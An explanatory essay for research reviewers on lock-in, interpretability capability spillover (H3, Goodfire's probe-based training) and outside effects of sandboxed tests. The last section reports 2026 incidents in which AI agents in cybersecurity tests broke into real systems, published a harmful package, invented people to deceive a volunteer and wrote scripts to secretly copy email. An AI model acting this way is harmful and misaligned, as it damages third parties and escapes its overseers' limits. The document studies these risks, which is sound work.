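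Arthur also explains why a government may be unable to restore the earlier balance between two competing technologies, even though it might be able to pay for either one to dominate. If rail has fallen behind road, a small subsidy will not revive it, while a large one could swing the whole market to rail and drive out road. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that buyers who choose according to what they expect others to choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

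Arthur calls an event "small" if it lies outside what the observer knows. An observer with unlimited knowledge would have foreseen the dog and never been in doubt about the side of the road. The same difficulty applies to the observer that Finnveden and his co-authors use. If that observer knows everything, nothing can lock in, because there was no uncertainty beforehand. Comparing the future with and without the action avoids this problem, because a dam changes the valley even if the observer could predict it perfectly.

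### A ball in an urn

A Pólya urn is a simpler model of the same kind of reinforcement. It might start with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value determined by chance. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that, with this start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

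The expected long-run share of red always equals its current share in the urn, which is 1/2 at the start. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected share rises to 2/3. After a hundred draws the urn holds 102 balls, and the next draw changes the expected share by less than 0.01. If there are 51 balls of each colour, for example, drawing a red raises it from 0.500 to about 0.505.

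The final share also gets easier to predict. Its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible results spread around the average, is about 29 percentage points at the start and 24 after the first draw. After a hundred draws that leave the colours level, it is about 5. The first draw has more influence than any later one, but most of the uncertainty remains after it. By the hundredth draw the urn has largely locked in, although nobody could identify a single draw that locked it in. This fits MacAskill's view that no sharp boundary separates lock-in from weaker kinds of dependence on the past.

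Suppose someone regrets the first red draw. Taking out the added ball at once restores the original one red and one black. After ten more draws, the urn will hold thirteen balls, of which about 8.7 on average will be red. Removing one red ball then lowers the expected final share of red only from about 67 percent to 64. Restoring the original urn would require removing all eleven added balls instead of one, although the original mistake is no larger.

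The effect depends heavily on the rule for adding balls. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) describes a "Balancing Process" in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so a red first draw leaves one red ball and two black. The extra black ball stays in the urn permanently, but the shares still drift back towards one half. Page generalises from this that past events may affect what happens next or where a process ends up, and that evidence of the first is not evidence of the second. In his historical example, gold strikes and trapping routes may have determined which parts of the American West were settled first, but people from Ohio would eventually have reached California anyway.

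Page also shows that increasing returns do not guarantee that early events matter. In another of his urn models, both colours reinforce themselves, but one reinforces itself much more strongly and always takes over in the end. Even if a reviewer learns that a project will attract money and followers, as research programmes often do, they still have to ask whether a rival approach would have overtaken it anyway.

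### Why watching is not enough

In a second urn, someone secretly picks a number at random between 0 and 1 and uses it at every step as the probability of adding a red ball. Mailler describes the standard result that this urn and the Pólya urn generate sequences of colours with exactly the same probabilities. With each new ball from the secret-number urn, a spectator learns more about a final share that was settled beforehand, whereas in the Pólya urn the draws themselves create the final share.

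A spectator who sees one red ball added should raise their estimate of the long-run red share from 1/2 to 2/3 in both cases. They could watch forever without learning which urn it is, so telling the urns apart requires intervening. Adding an extra red ball by hand to the fresh Pólya urn raises the expected long-run red share to 2/3, but doing the same to the other urn has no lasting effect because the secret number still determines the additions.

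Historians of technology face this problem without being able to intervene. Petrol cars seem to have pulled ahead of steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Arthur warns that petrol's dominance may have caused its superiority, rather than resulting from it as people naturally assume. If a technology improves through use, dominance gave petrol engines decades of development that steam engines never got. He thinks a properly developed steam car might have been better, though he advises caution about such engineering claims.

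Someone judging a research proposal faces a similar problem when the applicants say that a technology is coming regardless and that their work will only show how it behaves. Even an accurate forecast may not settle whether their work helped cause the technology's arrival. Better evidence would come from checking whether the technology still arrived in places where comparable work stopped or never started.

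### Whether anything could last that long

Many people doubt that present actions have any foreseeable effect on the distant future, because later events will cancel those effects. History has many supporting examples, such as Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich, which lasted twelve years. Page gives a more formal reason, the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has a finite number of possible states, the rules for moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however improbably, then its long-run pattern does not depend on where it began. Anyone who claims that an action will matter forever therefore has to say which condition fails. Page adds that a process with very many states may take so long to reach its long-run pattern that the theorem is no practical guide.

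An institution is likely to last for a very long time only if its yearly risk of collapse is very low. With a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically none of lasting a million. For a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could make risks that low achievable. They review why governments have fallen in the past, including invasion, the death of leaders, rebellion by the army and new technologies that favoured new values, and argue that an AGI-run institution with uncontested power could remove nearly all of these causes.

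The institution would first have to preserve its original purpose. Written constitutions leave gaps, but an AI system could store a detailed understanding of the founders' wishes, and people could ask it about cases the founders never imagined. Keeping several digital copies also protects the record from decay. If each of five copies independently has a 1 percent chance of error at a given point, the chance that a majority are wrong there is about 1 in 100,000, and more copies reduce it further. Storing the copies far apart protects them against earthquakes and fires.

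The institution would then have to keep the same goals. AI workers could replace the soldiers and officials whose loyalty regimes now depend on. Because these workers would keep learning, their goals might drift, so the institution could periodically start a fresh copy of the original system and have it judge hard cases. Finally, the institution would need to defend itself, which a dominant power could do by monitoring everyone who might build a rival.

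The three researchers call the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about the middle step, which assumes that someone works out how to give an AI system the intended goals. Nobody has done that yet. They also concede that they cannot list and exclude every possible source of drift. In the extreme case, an institution might have to halt progress in philosophy so that its AI systems never met an argument that changed their minds. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. These claims are about feasibility, and the researchers discuss only briefly whether anyone would choose to build such a society.

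MacAskill goes further and argues that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects of this kind. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which applies when an effect could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the future in a direction we can predict. Besides AGI-run institutions, he lists immortal rulers, people who can edit their own beliefs, and the first division of star systems among settlers, who might hold them indefinitely if defence in space is much easier than attack.

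He also suggests that a regime need not secure permanence all at once. It might entrench itself for ten years, use those years to secure twenty more, use the twenty to secure forty, and so on, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Because the periods double, seventeen stages would cover more than a million years. If each stage had a 90 percent chance of success, the regime would have roughly a one in six chance of getting through them all. The weak point is the assumption that a regime can use each period of power to secure a longer one, which past dictatorships have mostly failed to do.

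MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his own judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. The first draw from the two-ball urn happens to reduce the variance of the final share of red by exactly a third. On that comparison, this century would be unusually influential but would still leave most of the outcome open.

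Critics question both the premises and the mechanisms. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a response to an earlier book by MacAskill, treats three of his claims as contentious: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility gives way to later rigidity. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the 2025 paper, asks whether several undying institutions with conflicting values might compete and evolve much as species do, without ever settling. MacAskill's paper argues that a lasting advantage for defenders could freeze the balance between them, but he acknowledges that every such advantage so far, from castles to trenches, has been temporary.

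A small field of research on lock-in risk has grown up around these arguments. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who started Formation Research to study the subject, uses a less demanding definition than MacAskill's. It counts a feature of the world, typically a harmful one, as locked in if it stays stable for centuries or longer. The author calls this definition a bit vague and the list of routes to lock-in somewhat arbitrary. One route is a coup by someone who has trained a widely used AI system to be secretly loyal to them. One proposed remedy is to audit systems for hidden loyalties before release. Such an audit only reveals what is already in the model, but if it led a company to withdraw the model in time, it could prevent a regime from locking in much else.

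The period that matters may be a few decades for a new research method and a few centuries for a constitution. Few proposals call for a forecast over a million years. Once the reviewer has chosen a period, the useful evidence concerns what would sustain the project's effects after its funding ended and what would counteract them.

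## Checking whether interpretability research adds capabilities

Using an interpretability finding to build, train or run a model may cause capability spillover, which is an increase in what AI systems can do that comes from work done for another purpose, such as safety. A reviewer therefore needs to know who will learn the finding and what they could do with it.

Suppose a team discovers how a model tracks characters in a long story. While the team is only reading the model's internals, it can stop at any time and delete its notes, and only a few people know what it found. It might share the finding with forty researchers at other organisations who have promised not to use it to build stronger models. If one of them breaks the promise, nobody can undo the leak, but the team knows who had the information. Once the team publishes, anyone can use the finding, and nobody can list the people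 who have it.

A developer might also use the finding to change how it trains a model. If it has kept a copy of the earlier weights and hasn't released the new ones, it can go back to the old model in an afternoon. Retraining a private model can therefore be easier to undo than publishing the finding, even though retraining changes an AI system immediately and publication may have no effect. A reviewer can assess each stage separately, for example by approving the private study now and postponing the decision on publication until the team knows the results.

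### How induction heads led to H3

The best-documented case of spillover began with a study of how language models copy text. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use an operation called attention to compare each token with the ones before it. Each layer has several attention heads that make these comparisons separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", an induction head uses the first occurrence to make "sat" a more likely next word.

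An induction head predicts [B] when the text so far is [A][B] … [A]. It relies more on the current text than on the training data, so it can repeat sequences that are new to the model. Olsson and colleagues argued that, in both large models and small two-layer ones, these heads play a major role in in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve a competitor to the transformer. Attention becomes expensive for long texts because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it as each token arrives:

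*xᵢ* = **A** *xᵢ₋₁* + **B** *uᵢ*

*yᵢ* = **C** *xᵢ* + **D** *uᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the new input, *xᵢ* is the updated summary and *yᵢ* is the output. The bold letters are matrices, which set how much of the old summary to keep and how to use the new input. For *N* tokens, training time grows roughly as *N* log *N* instead of *N*². But state space models predicted language less well than transformers, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

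They tested small models on two artificial tasks. Olsson and colleagues had linked variants of these tasks to in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the letters, and has to output the matching number.

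| Two-layer model | Induction head task (percent) | Associative recall (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that earlier state space models could neither remember the token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens from different parts of the text. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. It puts two state space models in series. The first keeps a short record of the latest tokens, and the second can hold a token for the rest of the sequence. If "a" is followed by "3", a multiplication step between the two models stores the 3 in the second model's memory. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the 3.

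H3 also helped with real language. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million weights and the same training, H3 scored 21.0, a transformer 20.6, and the two earlier state space models 24.0 and 24.9. A hybrid with H3 in most layers and attention in two scored 19.6, better than the transformer. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion weights, scored 5.4, against 5.7 for a transformer of the same size trained on the same text collection. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

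### How much interpretability contributed

Some of these results come from outside interpretability research. The associative recall task dates from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, six years before the work on induction heads, and Fu and colleagues took the general form of the H3 layer from linear attention, an existing way to reduce the computation attention requires. They might have found the weakness with the older task alone, but the newer research made it much easier to notice. The earlier state space models scored 78 and 86 percent on associative recall, which looks like a modest shortfall, while one of them did barely better than guessing on the induction head task.

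The H3 hybrid's win over the transformer is weaker evidence of spillover because a hybrid without the H3 layer did almost as well. Fu and colleagues built this second hybrid from Gated State Spaces and two attention layers. Its perplexity was 19.8, compared with 19.6 for the H3 hybrid, although Gated State Spaces had done badly on both artificial tasks. So a hybrid could achieve 0.8 of the 1.0-point gain over the transformer without the layer designed around those tasks. The H3 layer made a much larger difference in models without attention, where its perplexity was 3 points lower than that of Gated State Spaces but still slightly higher than the transformer's.

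The speed also doesn't come from induction heads. State space models can generate text quickly because they use a summary instead of rereading everything, and they could do this before H3. Fu and colleagues wrote FlashConv to speed up training. It arranges the calculations to suit modern chips and works for other state space models too.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, predicted that the work would probably do little to shorten AI timelines, the time left before very powerful AI arrives. The post also covered Hyena, a later architecture whose designers had likewise credited research on induction heads. The post's author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but still took the case as evidence that understanding models better can help people make them more capable.

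The architecture has since spread further than that forecast suggests. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later developed a state space model called Mamba with Albert Gu, and they tested it on an induction head task. By 2025 Nvidia and IBM had released language models that, much like the H3 hybrid, combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers. The companies with the strongest closed models don't publish enough about their designs for outsiders to tell whether they use such hybrids too. It is also unclear how much later these hybrids would have appeared without the research on induction heads, since people already wanted an alternative to attention that needed less compute. H3 is therefore good evidence that spillover happens, but it doesn't show how much time the spillover saved.

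### The publication dispute of 2023

H3 worried some AI safety researchers, which was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan examined in 2023 whether to publish interpretability research. They recommended comparing how much a finding would advance capabilities with how much it would advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In their view, researchers could publish widely when the potential for capability gains was low, but should first share the work with a few trusted people and organisations when it was high.

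Researchers disagreed about the usual result of that comparison. One participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and have more people working on them, so a finding that could help with either will mostly help capabilities. Another replied that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little, while the first workable solution to a hard problem could be extremely valuable. A reviewer therefore needs to know what each field could already do without the finding, as well as how many people work in it.

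They also disagreed about what to study. The first participant wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values, because a broad attempt to understand how networks work would mostly produce ways to improve them. The objection was that a narrow project can solve only problems its designers already know about, whereas a broad one may reveal a danger nobody thought to look for. For a single grant, the narrower project is easier to assess because its likely uses are clearer in advance.

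In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued that some interpretability research should eventually be kept private. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood AI well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find serious capability improvements first, so they would need to start working privately before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important to keep research private when it aimed directly at capabilities.

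Soares's proposal requires researchers to recognise a dangerous finding before they publish it. The H3 case suggests that this will often be difficult. A study of how transformers repeat text does not obviously lead to a better alternative to transformers, and the people who made the connection were working on a different architecture. A network could reduce this risk by including specialists in other architectures, but that would also give the finding to the people most able to use it.

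A commenter on Soares's post objected that secrecy would do more harm than he supposed. The commenter argued that if interpretability is partly a set of software tools, it will improve as thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years in exchange for tools that let anyone easily look inside their models. The benefit of this exchange depends on people using the tools to find and fix dangerous behaviour, which better access makes possible but does not guarantee.

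The simplest argument for publishing interpretability research was that it had produced almost no lasting capability gains. Chan wrote in reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that other researchers had credited interpretability for their advances, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He didn't claim that this settled the matter. Few capability advances of any kind last, so each case provides little information, and a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

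The arithmetic supports his caution. If each published finding independently had a 10 percent chance of producing a lasting advance, twenty findings in a row would still produce none about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A short run of harmless publications therefore cannot rule out a risk that most reviewers would take seriously.

The methods may also have been too weak to help anyone. Several researchers in the dispute pointed out that interpretability had done little for safety either, and expected its usefulness for safety and capabilities to grow together. If they are right, an applicant who promises a much deeper understanding of models cannot cite the harmless record of shallower work as evidence that publishing is safe. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that researchers have mostly improved models by trial and error, but may look to interpretability for ideas as models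 become more expensive to train.

Two years later, Christopher Potts of Stanford University gave a very different account of the record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He was answering people who think interpretability is useless, so he counted capability gains as successes. His list includes H3 and BASED, another architecture influenced by research on induction heads. It also includes an image classifier from 2013 that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus improved with a method for tracing its decisions, and better image models that followed from the discovery of "register tokens". He also says that careful study of how transformers represent word order helped make very long prompts possible.

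Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis guided by intuition, and by that definition interpretability has contributed to some of the most important advances in AI. The 2023 dispute was mostly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal algorithms. There are few cases of that work adding capabilities, and H3 is the best known. A reviewer can avoid the argument over definitions by finding the past projects that most resemble the proposal and checking what other people built from them.

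Potts is less positive about what interpretability has done for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by studying the model's internals. Potts hopes that interpretability will eventually help with safety, but says it has not come close to doing so yet. If he is right about both capabilities and safety, interpretability's capability gains so far are better documented than its safety gains.

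### What publication makes permanent

Retracting a paper does not remove what other people have built from it. If Olsson and colleagues had retracted their paper in 2023, Fu and colleagues would still have had the H3 layer, and designers of later architectures would still have known which weakness to test for. Copies of a paper are as hard to take back as released weights, and readers can also pass the idea on from memory.

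Publishing a result may still have little effect on the trajectory if someone else would soon have found it. If other groups together have a 50 percent chance of finding it in any given year, the average wait is about two years, so publishing now brings the result forward by about that much. With a 5 percent chance, the average wait is about twenty years, so publication could change much more.

Some interpretability findings seem to have been reachable by more than one route. Activation addition is a way to alter a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Around the same time, another group developed a similar method called inference-time intervention, and participants in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* described the two as independent paths to nearly the same technique. One pair can't establish how often this happens,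 especially since people notice when two groups make the same discovery but have no comparable way to recognise a discovery that only one group could have made.

If others will soon find the same result, publication brings forward less harm but also less benefit. An applicant who uses likely rediscovery to dismiss the capability risk therefore cannot also claim the full safety benefit. The exception is when the likely rediscoverer is a company that would keep the result private. The company would then gain the capability anyway, and outside safety researchers would learn the result only if someone else published it.

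Published research can also affect AI systems directly, because developers train models on text from the web, which may include papers about models that deceived their testers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in the company's published experiments on deceptive models. This shows that a model can learn research material and repeat it as if it described the model's own situation, but it doesn't show that the material made the model dangerous. Researchers can reduce the exposure by publishing their conclusions and sharing raw transcripts only on request. They can also put a distinctive string of characters in each file, which lets developers filter the files out if they choose to.

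### Using interpretability to train models

With H3, people outside the original research used its explanation to produce a better design. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is trying to make this routine by using what it can read inside a model to control the model's training.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied this idea to hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning could reduce hallucinations by rewarding the model when a stronger model with web access confirms its claims, but checking every claim that way is expensive. Prasad and colleagues instead used probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate, for example, whether the model is making a claim it has no good basis for.

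The team started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with about 12 billion weights, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The team used these results to train two probes, one to locate claims and one to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it.

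Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and their scores became part of the reward. The team ran these probes on a copy of the original Gemma that stayed unchanged during training. Responses were also rewarded for being readable and relevant. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. The team estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, roughly ninety times as much.

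The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 came from retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting those changes into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. To get the full reduction, the system also had to generate 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and use the probes to choose among them.

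Much of the benefit did not require retraining. When the team left Gemma's weights unchanged but monitored its answers and inserted corrections, the reduction was comparable to the 31 percent that the retrained model achieved without inserted corrections. An operator can switch monitoring off at any time, so a reviewer could reasonably ask the applicant to try it first and retrain only if the extra improvement is worth having.

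The monitoring probes caught only 56 percent of the false claims in the main test, and the model mishandled 42 percent of those it was alerted to. Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so the probes and the evaluation could share some of its mistakes, although the team also checked samples by hand. A few answers broke down altogether after repeated or severe corrections.

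Critics worry that training a model to score well on an internal readout may teach it to satisfy the readout without changing the underlying behaviour, which would make the readout less reliable for later safety checks. Prasad and colleagues used the frozen copy partly to prevent this. After training, the reward probes chose corrections about equally well whether they read the frozen model or the trained one, though the team compared the two on a single training run. They acknowledge that the probes might fail under further training.

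One participant in *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a forum discussion of the company's plans, argues that training pressure will move into parts of the model that nobody understands. Another thinks some version of the approach could work, because human compassion seems to depend on a similar link between reward and belief. People feel for a friend who they believe is suffering far away, and this response doesn't usually disappear as they get older. The comparison offers some support for the approach, but it doesn't show that today's probes would last as well. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. This would help only if a model that learned to satisfy the first set did not also satisfy the second.

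Goodfire's plans go well beyond hallucinations. Each training example changes a model's weights in a way that can teach it several things at once. In the company's illustration, a model trained on arithmetic problems with answers in pirate language gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to separate these lessons and let the developer choose which ones the model learns. A developer could use this control to stop a model from picking up harmful habits, but Goodfire also expects it to help models learn from fewer examples and gain much more from the same increase in computing power.

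The company is seeking those gains, so they would not be spillover. A reviewer should assess such a project as capability research that may also improve safety, even if the applicant calls it interpretability.

The hallucination study is less clear-cut, because fewer false claims would make a model both safer to rely on and easier to sell. Prasad and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on ten standard benchmarks and found little change. Scores fell most on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (from 69.2 to 67.2), and rose most on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (from 26.3 to 27.3). The training does not seem to have made this model more capable in general.

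But benchmark results for one model cannot show what other people will do with the method. The same comparison would have found no spillover from the research on induction heads, because that research explained existing transformers without changing them. Prasad and colleagues suggest using their method to shorten models' code and reasoning without reducing performance, which would make the models cheaper to run. A reviewer should therefore ask specialists who build and train models what they would do with the finding. The reviewer should ask before publication, while the team can still keep the finding within a small group.

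## Checking what sandboxed tests let out

A sandboxed test looks easier to undo than a published finding, which nobody can make readers forget. People usually assume that whatever a model does in a sandbox stays there, so deleting the sandbox undoes the whole test, and for many tests this is nearly true. If a model fills in an imitation tax form on an isolated machine, for example, the testers can wipe the machine afterwards and keep only their notes.

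Sandboxed tests can still have four kinds of outside effects, and deleting the sandbox reverses none of them. The model may act on outside systems, such as by logging in to a real company's server. Private data may reach people who have no right to it. The testers may also learn new ways to draw out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. If they discover that a model solves twice as many problems with more time and better tools, anyone they tell can get the same improvement from it. Finally, a developer may later use the test environment for training.

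### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach that month. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that models from Meta and Google also breached outside systems during tests by Irregular, the security firm whose environments Anthropic had been using.

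The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed its own case in August. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A second testing firm reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

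In October, agents in a test by Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Trajectory Labs identified them as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* notes that Epoch has not verified this. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, so nothing outside the company needed repair.

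### What could be undone

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and deactivated and encrypted the research model most responsible. Shutting down the model was the nearest equivalent to deleting the test, but it did not repair Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, so the material most of its users rely on seems to be intact.

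Restoring the systems still took a lot of work. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had scattered pieces of test code across the machines, and staff struggled to tell it from hostile software. They rebuilt any system they had doubts about, which may have included some that were never harmed. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which left some of the work to people who had nothing to do with the test.

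Rebuilding a system does not make data private again after an outsider has seen it. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of its internal datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Deleting that dataset would not delete any copies already downloaded. If the data included test answers, developers could accidentally train a later model on them, and that model's score on the test would mean little.

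Anthropic's cases show the same limit for software. One Claude model published a harmful package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The registry's security systems removed the package, which protected everyone who had not yet installed it but could not undo its effects on those 15 systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In another case, Claude reached several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it cannot replace customers' addresses or medical details if the rows contain them.

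At a conference covered by Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said similar events could easily happen in financial markets. The effects would be harder to reverse there in one respect, because other traders might act on a false price long before anyone identified the cause.

Lost trust is the hardest loss for outsiders to measure. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, removed what the agent had left behind and told the users the agent had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but a volunteer who has learned that several friendly strangers were one test program may be slower to accept help from other strangers.

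Asking permission first seems to protect some of that trust. Trajectory Labs admitted that it had run its early experiments without Epoch's consent. From 26 October, Epoch agreed to take part in more experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. It received over 65,000 further requests, though it had treated similar traffic six days earlier as an incident.

### How long discovery took

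By Collingridge's test, a decision is corrigible only if people can discover a mistake quickly and repair it cheaply. Some testers took much longer than others to recognise what their agents had done.

| Test | Outside activity began | Testers recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three cases (earliest) | April | 24 July | At least 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
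| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch | 20 October | By the next morning | Under a day |

Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Without the review, they might never have learned they had anything to restore.

The nine days understate OpenAI's delay. An internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that observation was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed. By the time OpenAI made the link, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself.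 Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

The public waited even longer to learn about the cases. Irregular told all four companies in late July about the cases in its tests, but the companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Outsiders have found other traces. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept discovering public sites where agents had gathered. Volunteers were still publishing new reports on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page in October. One describes agents that seem to be searching historical newspapers, but the volunteers could not identify the model or its operator. Without an operator's name,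 the owner of an affected site cannot ask anyone for a list of what the agents did.

Faster discovery depends partly on how much a developer spends on monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring, which checks the reasoning that agents write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company already had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

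### What AISI's 122 runs measured

AISI gave seven models the same kind of cybersecurity challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them (8 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. The 8 percent is not a sandbox failure rate, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems.

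The 8 percent is not a general rate of misbehaviour either. Of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions, 9 were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond its permitted scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods, although some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Most of the unsanctioned actions were also part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

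The runs show that some models will deceive real people they can reach in order to finish a task, even though nobody told them to. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its security staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but that alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran.

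### Small risks over many runs

The earlier calculation for a group that has a chance each year to take an irreversible step also applies to repeated tests. If each run independently has a probability *p* of letting something out, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 0.1 percent per run, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

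| Risk per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |

Anthropic found breaches in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach would be about 4 percent in 1,000 runs and 35 percent in 10,000. Large developers carry out far more than 1,000 runs. These figures are rough, because four of the six runs used the same scenario and affected the same organisation, and the count includes only breaches the reviewers found.

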